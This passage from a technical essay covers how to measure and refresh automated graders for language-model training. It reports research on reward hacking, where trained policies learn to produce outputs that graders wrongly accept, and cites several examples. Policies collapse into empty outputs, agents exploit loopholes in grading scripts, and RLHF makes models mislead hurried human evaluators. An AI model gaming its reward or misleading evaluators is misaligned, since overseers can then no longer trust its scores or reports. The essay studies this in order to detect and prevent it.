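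Some of the evidence supports the correction only when the labels are fresh. Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six chatbots, using human votes as the truth. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the labeled sample for each chatbot was a random tenth of that chatbot's own comparisons, so the study did not test reuse across models.

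Fiedler recommends measuring J on each model's outputs before sharing labels between them. This check can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. In math with Mistral Large, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance. Their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. In engineering, the judge's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. These differences partly canceled out in J, but both inflated Gemma 3's corrected score.

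### Testing whether a calibration carries over

Landesberg and Narayan propose reusing the old calibration after checking it on a small labeled sample from each new policy. Their grader gives each response a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They use labeled outputs from one policy to learn the average quality that corresponds to each score, optionally accounting for response length. For each new policy, they compare this predicted quality with the labels on a sample of its outputs. If the differences between label and prediction, called residuals, average zero, the calibrated score is right on average for that policy. If not, they recommend recalibrating with the policy's own labels or not reporting its absolute score.

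Landesberg and Narayan tested whether a grader's calibration held for new policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B supplied the outputs for calibration, and GPT-4.1 nano was the inexpensive grader. The calibration passed the test for three new policies: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers, which the calibrated grader overrated by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan report that the error didn't change the policy's rank.

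The 405-billion-parameter model passed, which is the most relevant result for a team upgrading its policy and supports reuse. But that model comes from the same family as the 70-billion-parameter one. The only policy that failed was built to be bad, and a better policy whose rare errors look convincing is a harder case for a trusted set.

The reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment shows only that the relationship between GPT-4.1 nano's scores and GPT-5's carried over to three policies. If both models overrate the same style of answer, the residuals won't show it.

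A smaller experiment on programming tasks used unit tests as the reference. When GPT-4o mini graded its own programs, it overrated them by a statistically significant margin (average residual −0.065). This fits the earlier evidence that models grade their own mistakes leniently.

### What a test of the mean can miss

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. If each label is either correct or wrong and the policy is right about 80% of the time, an average over 100 labels has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The test would easily detect a shift of 31 points but would usually miss one of 5, which is about the true gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen in biology. Passing the test with 100 labels therefore rules out large errors but doesn't rule out errors as small as the typical difference between two competing models.

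Errors can also cancel. If the calibration overrates a policy's long answers by 10 points and underrates its short ones by the same amount, and the two are equally common, the average residual is zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which several judges looked reasonably well calibrated on data pooled across subject areas but their calibration drifted within individual areas. Some of the paper's labels came from automatic rules and a small verifier, so part of that drift may come from the labels rather than the judges. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that errors can cancel and suggest checking the residuals separately in ten score bands, which takes more labels.

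Even when the corrected average is right, the grader may have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the earlier grader's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on the new outputs, and its specificity from 0.68 to 0.48. If the new policy is right 80% of the time, the grader accepts 82.4% of its outputs, the same share as with the old rates. The old correction therefore still gives the correct accuracy of 80%, and a test of the mean passes. But J has fallen from 0.63 to 0.38, and the grader now accepts 52% of the wrong outputs instead of 32%. The team can safely report the policy's accuracy, but it would be mistaken to conclude that the grader is as good as before.

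## How training against a grader selects for its mistakes

Suppose two policies each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly. One was trained on a grader's rewards, and the other is a control that was not. The grader accepts 90% of the correct answers from each. It accepts 30% of the control's wrong answers but 80% of the trained policy's, because training reinforced the wrong answers the grader accepted and suppressed those it rejected. The trained policy therefore scores 87% and the control 72%.

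The two policies are equally able, so ability can't explain the 15-point difference. Greater ability can make errors harder or easier to catch, but training against the grader makes a policy more likely to produce the errors that the grader accepts.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to a question-answering task and a programming task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at either task, and the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. Hurried experts can therefore share an automated grader's weakness. A second grader can share it too, as in a 2026 experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi. Policies trained against judges that reason at length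 also fooled the separate reference judge, with an 89.6% win rate in one creative writing test.

### How rewards change the mix of outputs

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting policy:

average reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ old policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and a larger β increases the penalty for any departure from the old policy.

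At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β · log(new ÷ old) to be the same for every output, so

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same formula as an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a penalty, which real training only approximates. Its β is the inverse of the β here.

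Suppose one kind of wrong output makes up 0.1% of the old policy's outputs, and the grader gives it 6β more reward than the rest. Since exp(6) is about 403, its weight rises from 0.001 to 0.403, while the rest keep their weight of 0.999. Its new share is 0.403 ÷ (0.403 + 0.999), or about 29%. If the extra reward were 3β, the share would be 2%, and if it were 9β, the share would be 89%.

A random set of 500 old outputs has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none of this kind, so even if the experts labeled all 500 perfectly, the team would probably learn nothing about the error that is about to spread. A sample of 50 outputs from the new policy would contain about 14 of them.

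A grader that only accepts or rejects can have the same effect. For example, the grader that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones could be used to train a policy that is right half the time. If the grader always gives the same output the same verdict and the penalty is negligible, the new policy produces only outputs that the grader accepts, with 45 correct ones for every 15 wrong ones. The policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but the grader's specificity on the new outputs falls from 0.70 to zero because it accepts every remaining error.

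This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are repeatable. If it accepted each wrong output with 30% probability, regardless of its content, all wrong outputs would earn the same average reward, and training couldn't favor one over another. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random, and calls errors systematic if they depend on the question and the output, which lets a policy learn to trigger or avoid them.

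### The errors that matter

In training, the importance of a kind of error depends on how often the current policy makes it and how much reward it earns:

weight = share of the current policy's outputs × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Under the reweighting formula, this weight is the rate at which the error's share grows as 1/β increases. A wrong output that earns less than the average has a negative weight, because training makes it rarer. An error the policy never makes has a weight of zero, however badly the grader would misjudge it. In the example, the weight is about 0.006β on the old outputs and 1.23β on the new ones, roughly 200 times as large.

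Average agreement with the experts counts every labeled output equally, whichever policy wrote it. Suppose the grader in the example is wrong only about the rare kind of output and correctly accepts all the others. It agrees with the experts on 99.9% of the old outputs but only 71% of the new ones. A second grader that errs at random on 5% of outputs would agree 95% of the time on both. The first grader therefore scores higher on the old set, even though it is much worse to train against.

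Egashira and colleagues tested how different grader errors affect training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly, and deliberately added errors to that grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the grader also accepted answers close to the right one, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and progress stalled because almost every output earned the full reward.

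The team then had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, which lowered its initial false acceptance rate. But the policies trained against it did worse, especially OLMo. Comparing the two graders on the starting policy's outputs would have favored the more harmful one.

The damage from an error depends on more than its weight. In other runs, the grader accepted any output containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct answers was 85.6% without added errors, 64.3% when the word usually came with sound reasoning, and 0.6% when it came with a habit that ruined the arithmetic. Across many such triggers, Egashira and colleagues found that the result depended on how common the associated behavior was at the start and whether it accompanied correct answers. Behavior that accompanied wrong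 answers led to collapse if it was common and usually died out if it was rare.

### Accuracy on a fixed set and behavior in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on a fixed set and then trained policies against them. Four existing models wrote the set's 8,000 answers to math questions. GPT-4o labeled each one by comparing it with the known answer, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators (F1 of 0.98 on a sample of 1,000).

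The team trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. A program checked its answers by rule, and in most runs a language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. The table gives each grading model's precision (the share of the answers it accepts that are correct) and sensitivity on answers the program had rejected. The last column is the policy's average score on six math benchmarks at the best point of the run.

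| Model giving the second opinion | Precision | Sensitivity | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning improved the DeepSeek model on both measures. Judging by the precision of random guessing, about 17% of these answers were correct, so the model's false acceptance rate was roughly 5% both before and after fine-tuning. A team choosing by Youden's J would have picked the fine-tuned version. But after about 450 steps of training a policy against that version, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the grader accepted even though they contained no real answer. The policy's benchmark scores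 then collapsed, which the table doesn't show because it uses the best point of each run.

The same thing happened on two other question collections. On a second math collection, the policy trained with the fine-tuned grader scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the policy trained with the program alone. On general science, the grader-trained policy scored 35.9 on a graduate-level test, below both the untrained policy (36.4) and the policy trained with the program alone (41.4). In the science run, the gap between the grader's reward and GPT-4o's reached about 0.2. For the gap to be that large, the grader must have wrongly accepted at least a fifth of all outputs, several times the share expected from the fixed set.

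The original DeepSeek model could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues tested the graders with 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answer, it accepted several kinds more than 20% of the time. No policy exploited this during training. The team suspects that its policy was too weak to find this flaw, which would fit a definition that counts only the errors a policy actually makes. If so, the same grader could fail with a stronger policy.

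Gupta and Joshi report other cases in which training exposed grader errors that a fixed test set would have understated. With one yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs. In medicine, a weak judge scored answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65%.

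Some results also count against a simple version of the argument. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it, so accuracy on a fixed set is somewhat informative. Incomplete test suites for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but their false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. When researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, policies exploited only six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Training selects for an error only if the policy can find and repeat it. Most of this evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

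### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect with reward models, before language models became common graders. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then used a smaller model's scores either to train a policy or to pick the best of n answers. As optimization continued, the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, which represented true quality, rose and then fell.

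If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, picking the best of n answers changed true quality by

d · (a − b · d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it still fit at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount, which is some evidence that the effect is separate from ability, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

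Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in reward is a real gain in quality and the other half comes from selecting for lucky noise, so true quality still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on.

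*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gain that M labeled comparisons can support grows roughly with the square root of log M, so doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. Their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, all between answers from the starting policy, fit this form well.

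### Reward-model error as covariate shift

The theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers one that can't match people's preferences everywhere. Training fits that model most closely to the outputs common in its data, which come from the starting policy. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score a different mix of outputs while people's preferences stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift.

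More labels on old outputs don't solve the problem. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model would reach the best fit for the old policy's outputs, which generally isn't the best fit for the current policy's. An expert-labeled test set drawn from the old outputs won't reveal this mismatch, because it tests the reward model on the outputs the model fits best.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by weighting each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to produce its two answers. They retrain the reward model on the weighted comparisons, continue training the policy, and repeat, without collecting new labels. On a summarization task judged by a larger reward model, a billion-parameter policy trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

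The weights may not have caused most of this improvement. Exact weights vary so much that the team raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. The team also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%. Three rounds reached 71.7%.

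Weighting also can't replace missing examples, and it relies heavily on rare ones. If exactly one of the 500 old outputs in the earlier example is of the rare kind, its weight would be about 288, while each of the others would have a weight of 0.71. That one output would account for 45% of the total weight, so a mistake in its label would make the estimate badly wrong.

### Whether a penalty for drift prevents this

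Increasing β limits the damage. If β doubles, the rare error's advantage is three times β instead of six, and its share rises to 2% instead of 29%. But an equally rare kind of excellent output with the same advantage would also stop at 2%, because the penalty restrains every change in the policy, whether or not the grader has judged the outputs correctly.

A policy can also change in an important way while its KL divergence stays small. When the rare error rises to 29%, the divergence is only about 1.4, which is the same as for picking the best of ten answers, by the formula Gao and colleagues use.

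In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve a policy's true quality at a given distance from its starting point, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues found that tuning β helped ordinary training but didn't match their method. Huang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so their runs don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse.

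A well-chosen penalty can keep training near the peak of true quality. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This gives a rate of growth but no stopping point, so a team still needs some measure of true quality to tell whether training has passed the peak.

### Whether a stronger grader prevents this

Stronger graders help on average, but size alone doesn't guarantee that a grader is hard to fool. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models led to less overoptimization. In the tests with misleading answers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of them on average. But a math-specialized model of the same size accepted 12.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of one kind that hardly ever fooled the 14- or 72-billion-parameter versions.

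The type of grader may matter more than its size. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The grader's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout training, and the policy kept improving. xVerify-3B is far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter models that misleading answers sometimes fooled, but this was one run with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

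A stronger grader also can't fix flawed instructions. In the medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrongly credited criteria didn't grow when the judge was strong. But judges who didn't use the criteria still preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The grader was applying the criteria correctly, but they left out things that made an answer good.

These experiments mostly used graders from 2024 and 2025. The strongest graders of 2026 may be harder for the same policies to exploit, but developers now train stronger policies too.

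### Whether a rule-based check prevents this

Rule-based programs largely avoid this problem on math questions with short answers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the answers these programs accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, and the reward they gave stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

However, the programs falsely rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and more as the models that wrote the answers got stronger. On general science questions, the program used in training recognized only 47% of correct answers. Policies can often learn despite such errors. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer in English, the policies still learned the arithmetic after a delay, and Qwen did so by switching to Chinese. False rejections can therefore select for odd behavior too, but this grader still rewarded only correct answers.

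A grading rule is much less safe when it checks something that only tends to accompany success. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose program checks only whether the predicted labels are right, although the task is to find the general rule behind them. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed labels instead of finding a rule. Thirteen frontier models exploited loopholes in scripts that grade tool-using agents, at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Closing the loopholes reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success on the tasks.

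## Replacing old items with outputs of the current model

The most direct way to find out how a grader handles a new policy's outputs is to have experts label some of them. In a refresh, a team adds newly labeled outputs from the current policy to its trusted set or replaces old items with them. Reasons to refresh include a new policy version, an old calibration that fails a check on a small new sample, and a training run whose reward keeps rising while nobody knows whether quality is rising too.

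### The steps of a refresh

1. Fix the grader. Record its model version, instructions, settings and threshold, and change none of them until the refresh is over. Otherwise a change in the error rates could come from the grader as easily as from the outputs.
2. Draw a random sample of the policy's current outputs on the tasks that matter, before any filtering. A sample of accepted outputs alone would contain no false rejections.
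3. Have experts label the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. An expert who knows that the grader accepted a proof may look less hard for a mistake. Mix in some old outputs, unmarked, to find out whether the experts' standards have changed.
4. Run the fixed grader on the old and new outputs, and compare sensitivity and specificity separately.
5. Add targeted samples of rare but important kinds of output, and record how likely each output was to be chosen.
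6. Keep part of the old set as a separate block, to catch errors that a later grader might start accepting again.
7. Record the versions. For each item, note which policy wrote it, which instructions the experts followed, and whether anyone has used it to build a grader.

In the first example of a trusted set, the grader accepted 90 of 100 correct outputs and 30 of 100 wrong ones. Suppose experts label 300 random outputs from a new policy and find 240 correct and 60 wrong, and the same grader accepts 228 of the correct outputs and 33 of the wrong ones. Its sensitivity has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, a change of about 1.5 standard errors, which could be luck. Its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.45, a change of about 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Youden's J has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, although plain agreement with the experts has risen from 80% to 85%.

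Sixty wrong outputs are too few to show which kinds of error the grader misses. The team can look for more wrong outputs where they are likely, such as among those that the grader accepts and a second grader rejects. Suppose 1,000 of the policy's 10,000 outputs are in this group. Experts label 200 of them and find 120 wrong. They also label 300 random outputs from the other 9,000 and find 45 wrong, of which the grader accepted 15.

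Adding these up gives a false acceptance rate of 135 in 165, or 82%, which is far too high because the team went looking for false acceptances. Each label in the first group stands for 5 outputs, and each label in the second stands for 30. The weighted rate is

(120 × 5 + 15 × 30) ÷ (120 × 5 + 45 × 30) = 1,050 ÷ 1,950 = 54%.

Without a record of how the team chose the outputs, nobody could make this correction.

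### Labels that measure a grader and labels that train it

The team can also use new labels to improve the grader, either by retraining it on them or by rewriting its instructions to fit them. But the team then needs different labels to test the grader.

A team should decide at random which items to use for training and which for measurement, before anyone looks at the grader's mistakes. In the example, the grader wrongly accepted 33 of the 60 wrong outputs. If the team retrained it on those 33 and kept the other 27 for testing, even the old grader would have perfect specificity on that test, because it had already rejected all 27. With a random split, targeted samples full of mistakes can go mostly to training, while the team measures the grader on random samples or samples with known weights.

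Keeping training and test outputs separate isn't enough if they answer the same questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to pick the correct one of two answers to a math problem. Their best judge got 81.3% of new answer pairs right when the problems had appeared in its training data, but only 71.1% when they hadn't. The problems it had seen weren't easier, since before training the model scored 37.7% on them and 38.0% on the others. A team that splits its labels by output instead of by question could overrate its grader by several percentage points.

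A team can use the same label first to measure the current grader and then to train the next version, which needs other labels for its own test.

### How much newer training data helped

Singh and colleagues mainly asked how long a trained judge stays useful as the models it grades improve. They sorted nine open models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the olympiad-style problems in the DeepScaleR collection, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct and a wrong answer by the same model, with the known solution as the label. The two groups' answers covered the same problems.

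The team then fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods, on answers from either the weak or the strong group. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows how the largest judge, Mistral-24B, scored on problems it hadn't trained on. This version was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of good and bad verdicts.

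| Answers used to train the judge | Score on weak models' answers | Score on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Weak models' | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Strong models' | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Weak models', then strong models' | 66.8 | 66.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Outdated training data can't be the whole reason, because untrained models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers. A fairer test compares judges on the same answers. On the strong models' answers, judges trained on strong models' answers beat those trained on weak models' answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B, but the detailed results show that it belongs to Ministral-8B.) The gains were smaller on the MMLU-Pro exam questions,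 at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Updating an existing judge helped less than training a new one. Mistral-24B gained 0.7 points on the strong models' answers from further training, compared with 4.4 from starting over. Ministral-8B gained nothing from further training, and Llama-3.1-8B gained about half as much as it did from starting over. The scores Singh and colleagues report on new problems don't support their claim that the benefit of starting over largely disappears. The updated judges got one pass of training on the strong models' answers and the new judges got three, so training the updated judges for longer might have narrowed the gap.

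This experiment varied the judges' training data and took its labels from answer keys instead of experts, so it is only indirect evidence about refreshing a trusted set. However, the results show that an old test set can make an outdated judge look better than an updated one. On the weak models' answers, the judge with the older training data scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, so a team that tested only on those answers would have kept the outdated judge most of the time.

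Some of those six leads are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest reversal is for Mistral-24B with a combined training method, where the outdated judge led by 2.9 points on the weak models' answers but trailed by 5.9 on the strong models' answers. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, these gaps are about 2.2 and 4.5 standard errors if the pairs are independent.

### Collecting labels while the policy trains

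Labeling the current policy's outputs goes back to the first experiments in training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People picked the best of four outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores.

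In the offline runs, all labeled outputs came from the starting model. In the online runs, people kept labeling the policy's latest outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The team collected three quarters of the additional labels in the first half of the run. Each retraining started from scratch and used every label collected so far, including those for older outputs.

Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline policy's 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The new labels made no clear difference when the task was to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labelers chose the offline policy's text 50% of the time for the cheerful style and 48% for the descriptive style. The style tasks needed only about 5,000 labels, compared with 60,000 for summaries, so the reward model may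 have learned enough from the starting model's outputs.

New labels didn't correct the labelers' shortcuts. The summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, yet labelers preferred their summaries even to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The same company supplied the labelers for training and for the final comparisons, so the 71% may partly reflect this habit. Labels on current outputs can repeat the errors in the old ones, and a policy trained on them will learn to exploit those errors.

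Later projects repeatedly collected new labels as part of ordinary training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) labeled new policies' outputs to improve their reward model on high-scoring answers, and Meta refreshed its preference data repeatedly for Llama 2 (2023). These labels were mainly training data, so a team that does the same still has to set some aside for measurement.

### Grading criteria that change with the policy

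Some researchers have a language model rewrite the grading rubric as the model being trained improves, which requires little or no new human labeling. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define rubrics as structured sets of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. A medical rubric might cover whether an answer names the right drug, gives the dose and warns about side effects.

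A fixed rubric can saturate during training, much as a test set does. According to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a better policy's answers often all meet broad criteria such as helpfulness and clarity, but still differ in narrower ways, such as a missed constraint or a flawed step. Many training algorithms reward an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt. If every answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, and the policy learns nothing from it.

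In DynamicRubric, a rubric generator reads a prompt together with eight answers from the current policy, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights. A second model, which doesn't change during training, checks each answer against them. The generator earns more reward for criteria that divide the answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, it contributes

v(1 − v),

which is 0.25 when half of the answers meet it and zero when all or none do. The information that a test item provides about graders has the same form.

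A criterion that divides the answers may still favor the worse ones. "Supports its claims with evidence" and "offers no evidence for its claims" divide the answers equally well, so they earn the same v(1 − v) reward. DynamicRubric therefore also rewards the generator when its criteria put seven ranked answers to the same prompt in the right order. In these experiments, the rankings came from an existing dataset rather than the current policy's outputs, so although the method adapts to new answers, its information about which answers are better came from old ones.

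An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DynamicRubric had a win rate of 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. The same policy reached 58.5% with fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model, and 38.5% without this training. DynamicRubric also led on three other benchmarks, and it stayed ahead when GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. These results don't isolate the effect of updating the rubrics, because the generator that wrote the fixed ones was neither shown the answers nor trained for the task.

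A second experiment is closer to this case. After one round of training, the team kept training the improved policy, either with the existing rubric generator or with one updated on the improved policy's answers. The updated generator led to larger gains on all four benchmarks. When the team instead trained the generator further on the original policy's answers, it sometimes got worse.

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) update both the policy and the rubric generator at every training step. The generator earns reward for rubrics that spread out the answers' scores, cover different aspects of quality, resemble a rubric written in advance, and help the policy revise its answers. They trained on HealthBench, a collection of medical questions with detailed rubrics. On its hard cases, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6% of the available points on average, compared with 27.8%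 when it trained on the original fixed rubrics and 22.5% before training. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the lead over fixed rubrics was smaller (42.3% to 38.3%).

Updating the rubrics explains only part of the improvement, because a frozen generator also beat the fixed rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers in both training and the final tests, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The team also ran each experiment only once.

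When trained without the rubrics written in advance, the 4-billion-parameter policy still scored 34.0% on HealthBench, but its score on a second set of medical questions fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%. With those rubrics, its score on the second set rose to 60.5%. The drop would be consistent with Ding and colleagues' warning that a generator and policy built on the same model may reinforce each other's biases.

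In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) train a rubric generator without human labels. For some training pairs, they assume that the current policy's answer is better than one from earlier in training. If the policy has learned to exploit its judge, this assumption is wrong, and the pairs teach the generator to favor the exploit.

The method worked well in their experiments. The policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Several of the benchmarks have math or coding answers that a program can check, so the result doesn't depend only on grades from a model. Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model whose high scores Wang questioned, scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced the weakest policy in the comparison, at 59.7%.

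Machine-written criteria are no substitute for expert labels. They can keep the rewards spread out, but this doesn't show that higher-scoring answers are better. A team that uses changing rubrics has to periodically save a version of the rubric generator and test it on expert-labeled outputs from the current policy. The result applies to that version, so later updates may require another check.

### Keeping older failures in the set

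If a trusted set contains only current outputs, the team can miss the return of an old problem. In the earlier example with three kinds of error, slips made up 70% of the old policy's errors but only 10% of the new policy's, and grader A accepted 2% of them. Suppose an update to the grader raises that acceptance rate to 50%. On the new policy's errors, the grader's false acceptance rate rises by 0.1 × 0.48, or 4.8 points. With 60 wrong outputs, the rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the team would probably not notice the change. On the old policy's errors, the rate rises by almost 34 points, which would be hard to miss.

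The change matters even though the current policy rarely makes slips. If the team trains against the updated grader, answers with slips will often earn full reward, and the policy may start making them again. The team may also need to grade an older or smaller model that still makes slips.

Real graders do lose some ability on older outputs. In the *AutoRefine* study of judges for code changes, the newer judge did worse on older changes than its predecessor, though this may be partly because the predecessor was closely fitted to the changes used to tune it. Of two Mistral-24B judges trained with DPO, the one trained on strong models' answers scored 2.3 points lower on weak models' answers than the one trained on weak models' answers. This loss was smaller than its 4.4-point gain on strong models' answers, and keeping a block of old items in the test set lets a team see the loss as well as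 the gain.

Such a block should include every kind of error found so far, with enough examples of each to reveal a large change. Its purpose is to detect regressions, so it doesn't have to match the current error mix, and the team should report its results separately. Combining the 100 old wrong outputs from the example with the 60 new ones would give a specificity of 0.61, which isn't the grader's specificity on either policy's outputs.

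### Comparing results across versions

Changing the trusted set makes it harder to tell whether a grader has improved. If one grader has a J of 0.60 on last year's set and its successor has a J of 0.60 on this year's, the successor could be a better grader tested on harder outputs, or it could be no better and tested on outputs that are no harder.

Running both graders on both sets resolves this. In the table of Mistral-24B results, the older grader, trained on weak models' answers, scored 68.6 on such answers, and the newer grader, trained on strong models' answers, scored 69.7 on those. A team that tested each grader only on the kind of answers it was trained on would see an improvement of about one point. The other two scores show that the newer grader is 4.4 points better than the older one on strong models' answers and 2.3 points worse on weak models' answers.

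The team can run the old grader on the new outputs only while the provider still offers the model behind it. After that, the team can still run the new grader on the old set and compare the results with the old grader's saved verdicts, so it should store every verdict as well as the overall scores.

Organizations that set exams have a similar problem. They replace questions every year, and last year's students can't take the new exam, so a higher average could mean better students or easier questions. They therefore keep some questions from the previous year. If this year's students do no better on the shared questions but much better on the rest, the new questions are probably easier. Adjusting the scores to account for this is called equating.

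The item response model uses only the difference between a grader's ability θ and an item's difficulty b, so adding the same number to every θ and b does not change its predictions. Separate analyses of the old and new sets can therefore use different zero points. Suppose the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 in the old analysis and −0.5 in the new one. Adding 0.7 to every θ and b in the new analysis puts both on the same scale. If the old grader's ability was 1.5 in the old analysis and the new grader's was 1.1 in the new one, this adjustment raises the new grader's ability to 1.8, so it is the better grader even though its original number was lower.

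Equating assumes that the shared items have kept the same difficulty relative to the other items. If the new grader trained on them, they will seem easier than they are, and the adjustment will exaggerate its ability. The method also needs verdicts from many graders to estimate each item's difficulty, and its single ability scale hides differences between kinds of error. A team with only two or three graders would do better to compare the graders' error rates on the shared items directly, one kind of error at a time.

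The experts' standards can also change between versions. If they become stricter, some outputs once labeled correct will be labeled wrong. A grader that accepts those outputs will appear to have lost specificity, even though its verdicts haven't changed. The old outputs mixed into the new labeling batch can reveal a change in standards. If the experts now reject many that earlier experts accepted, the team has to relabel the old set by the new standard before comparing error rates.

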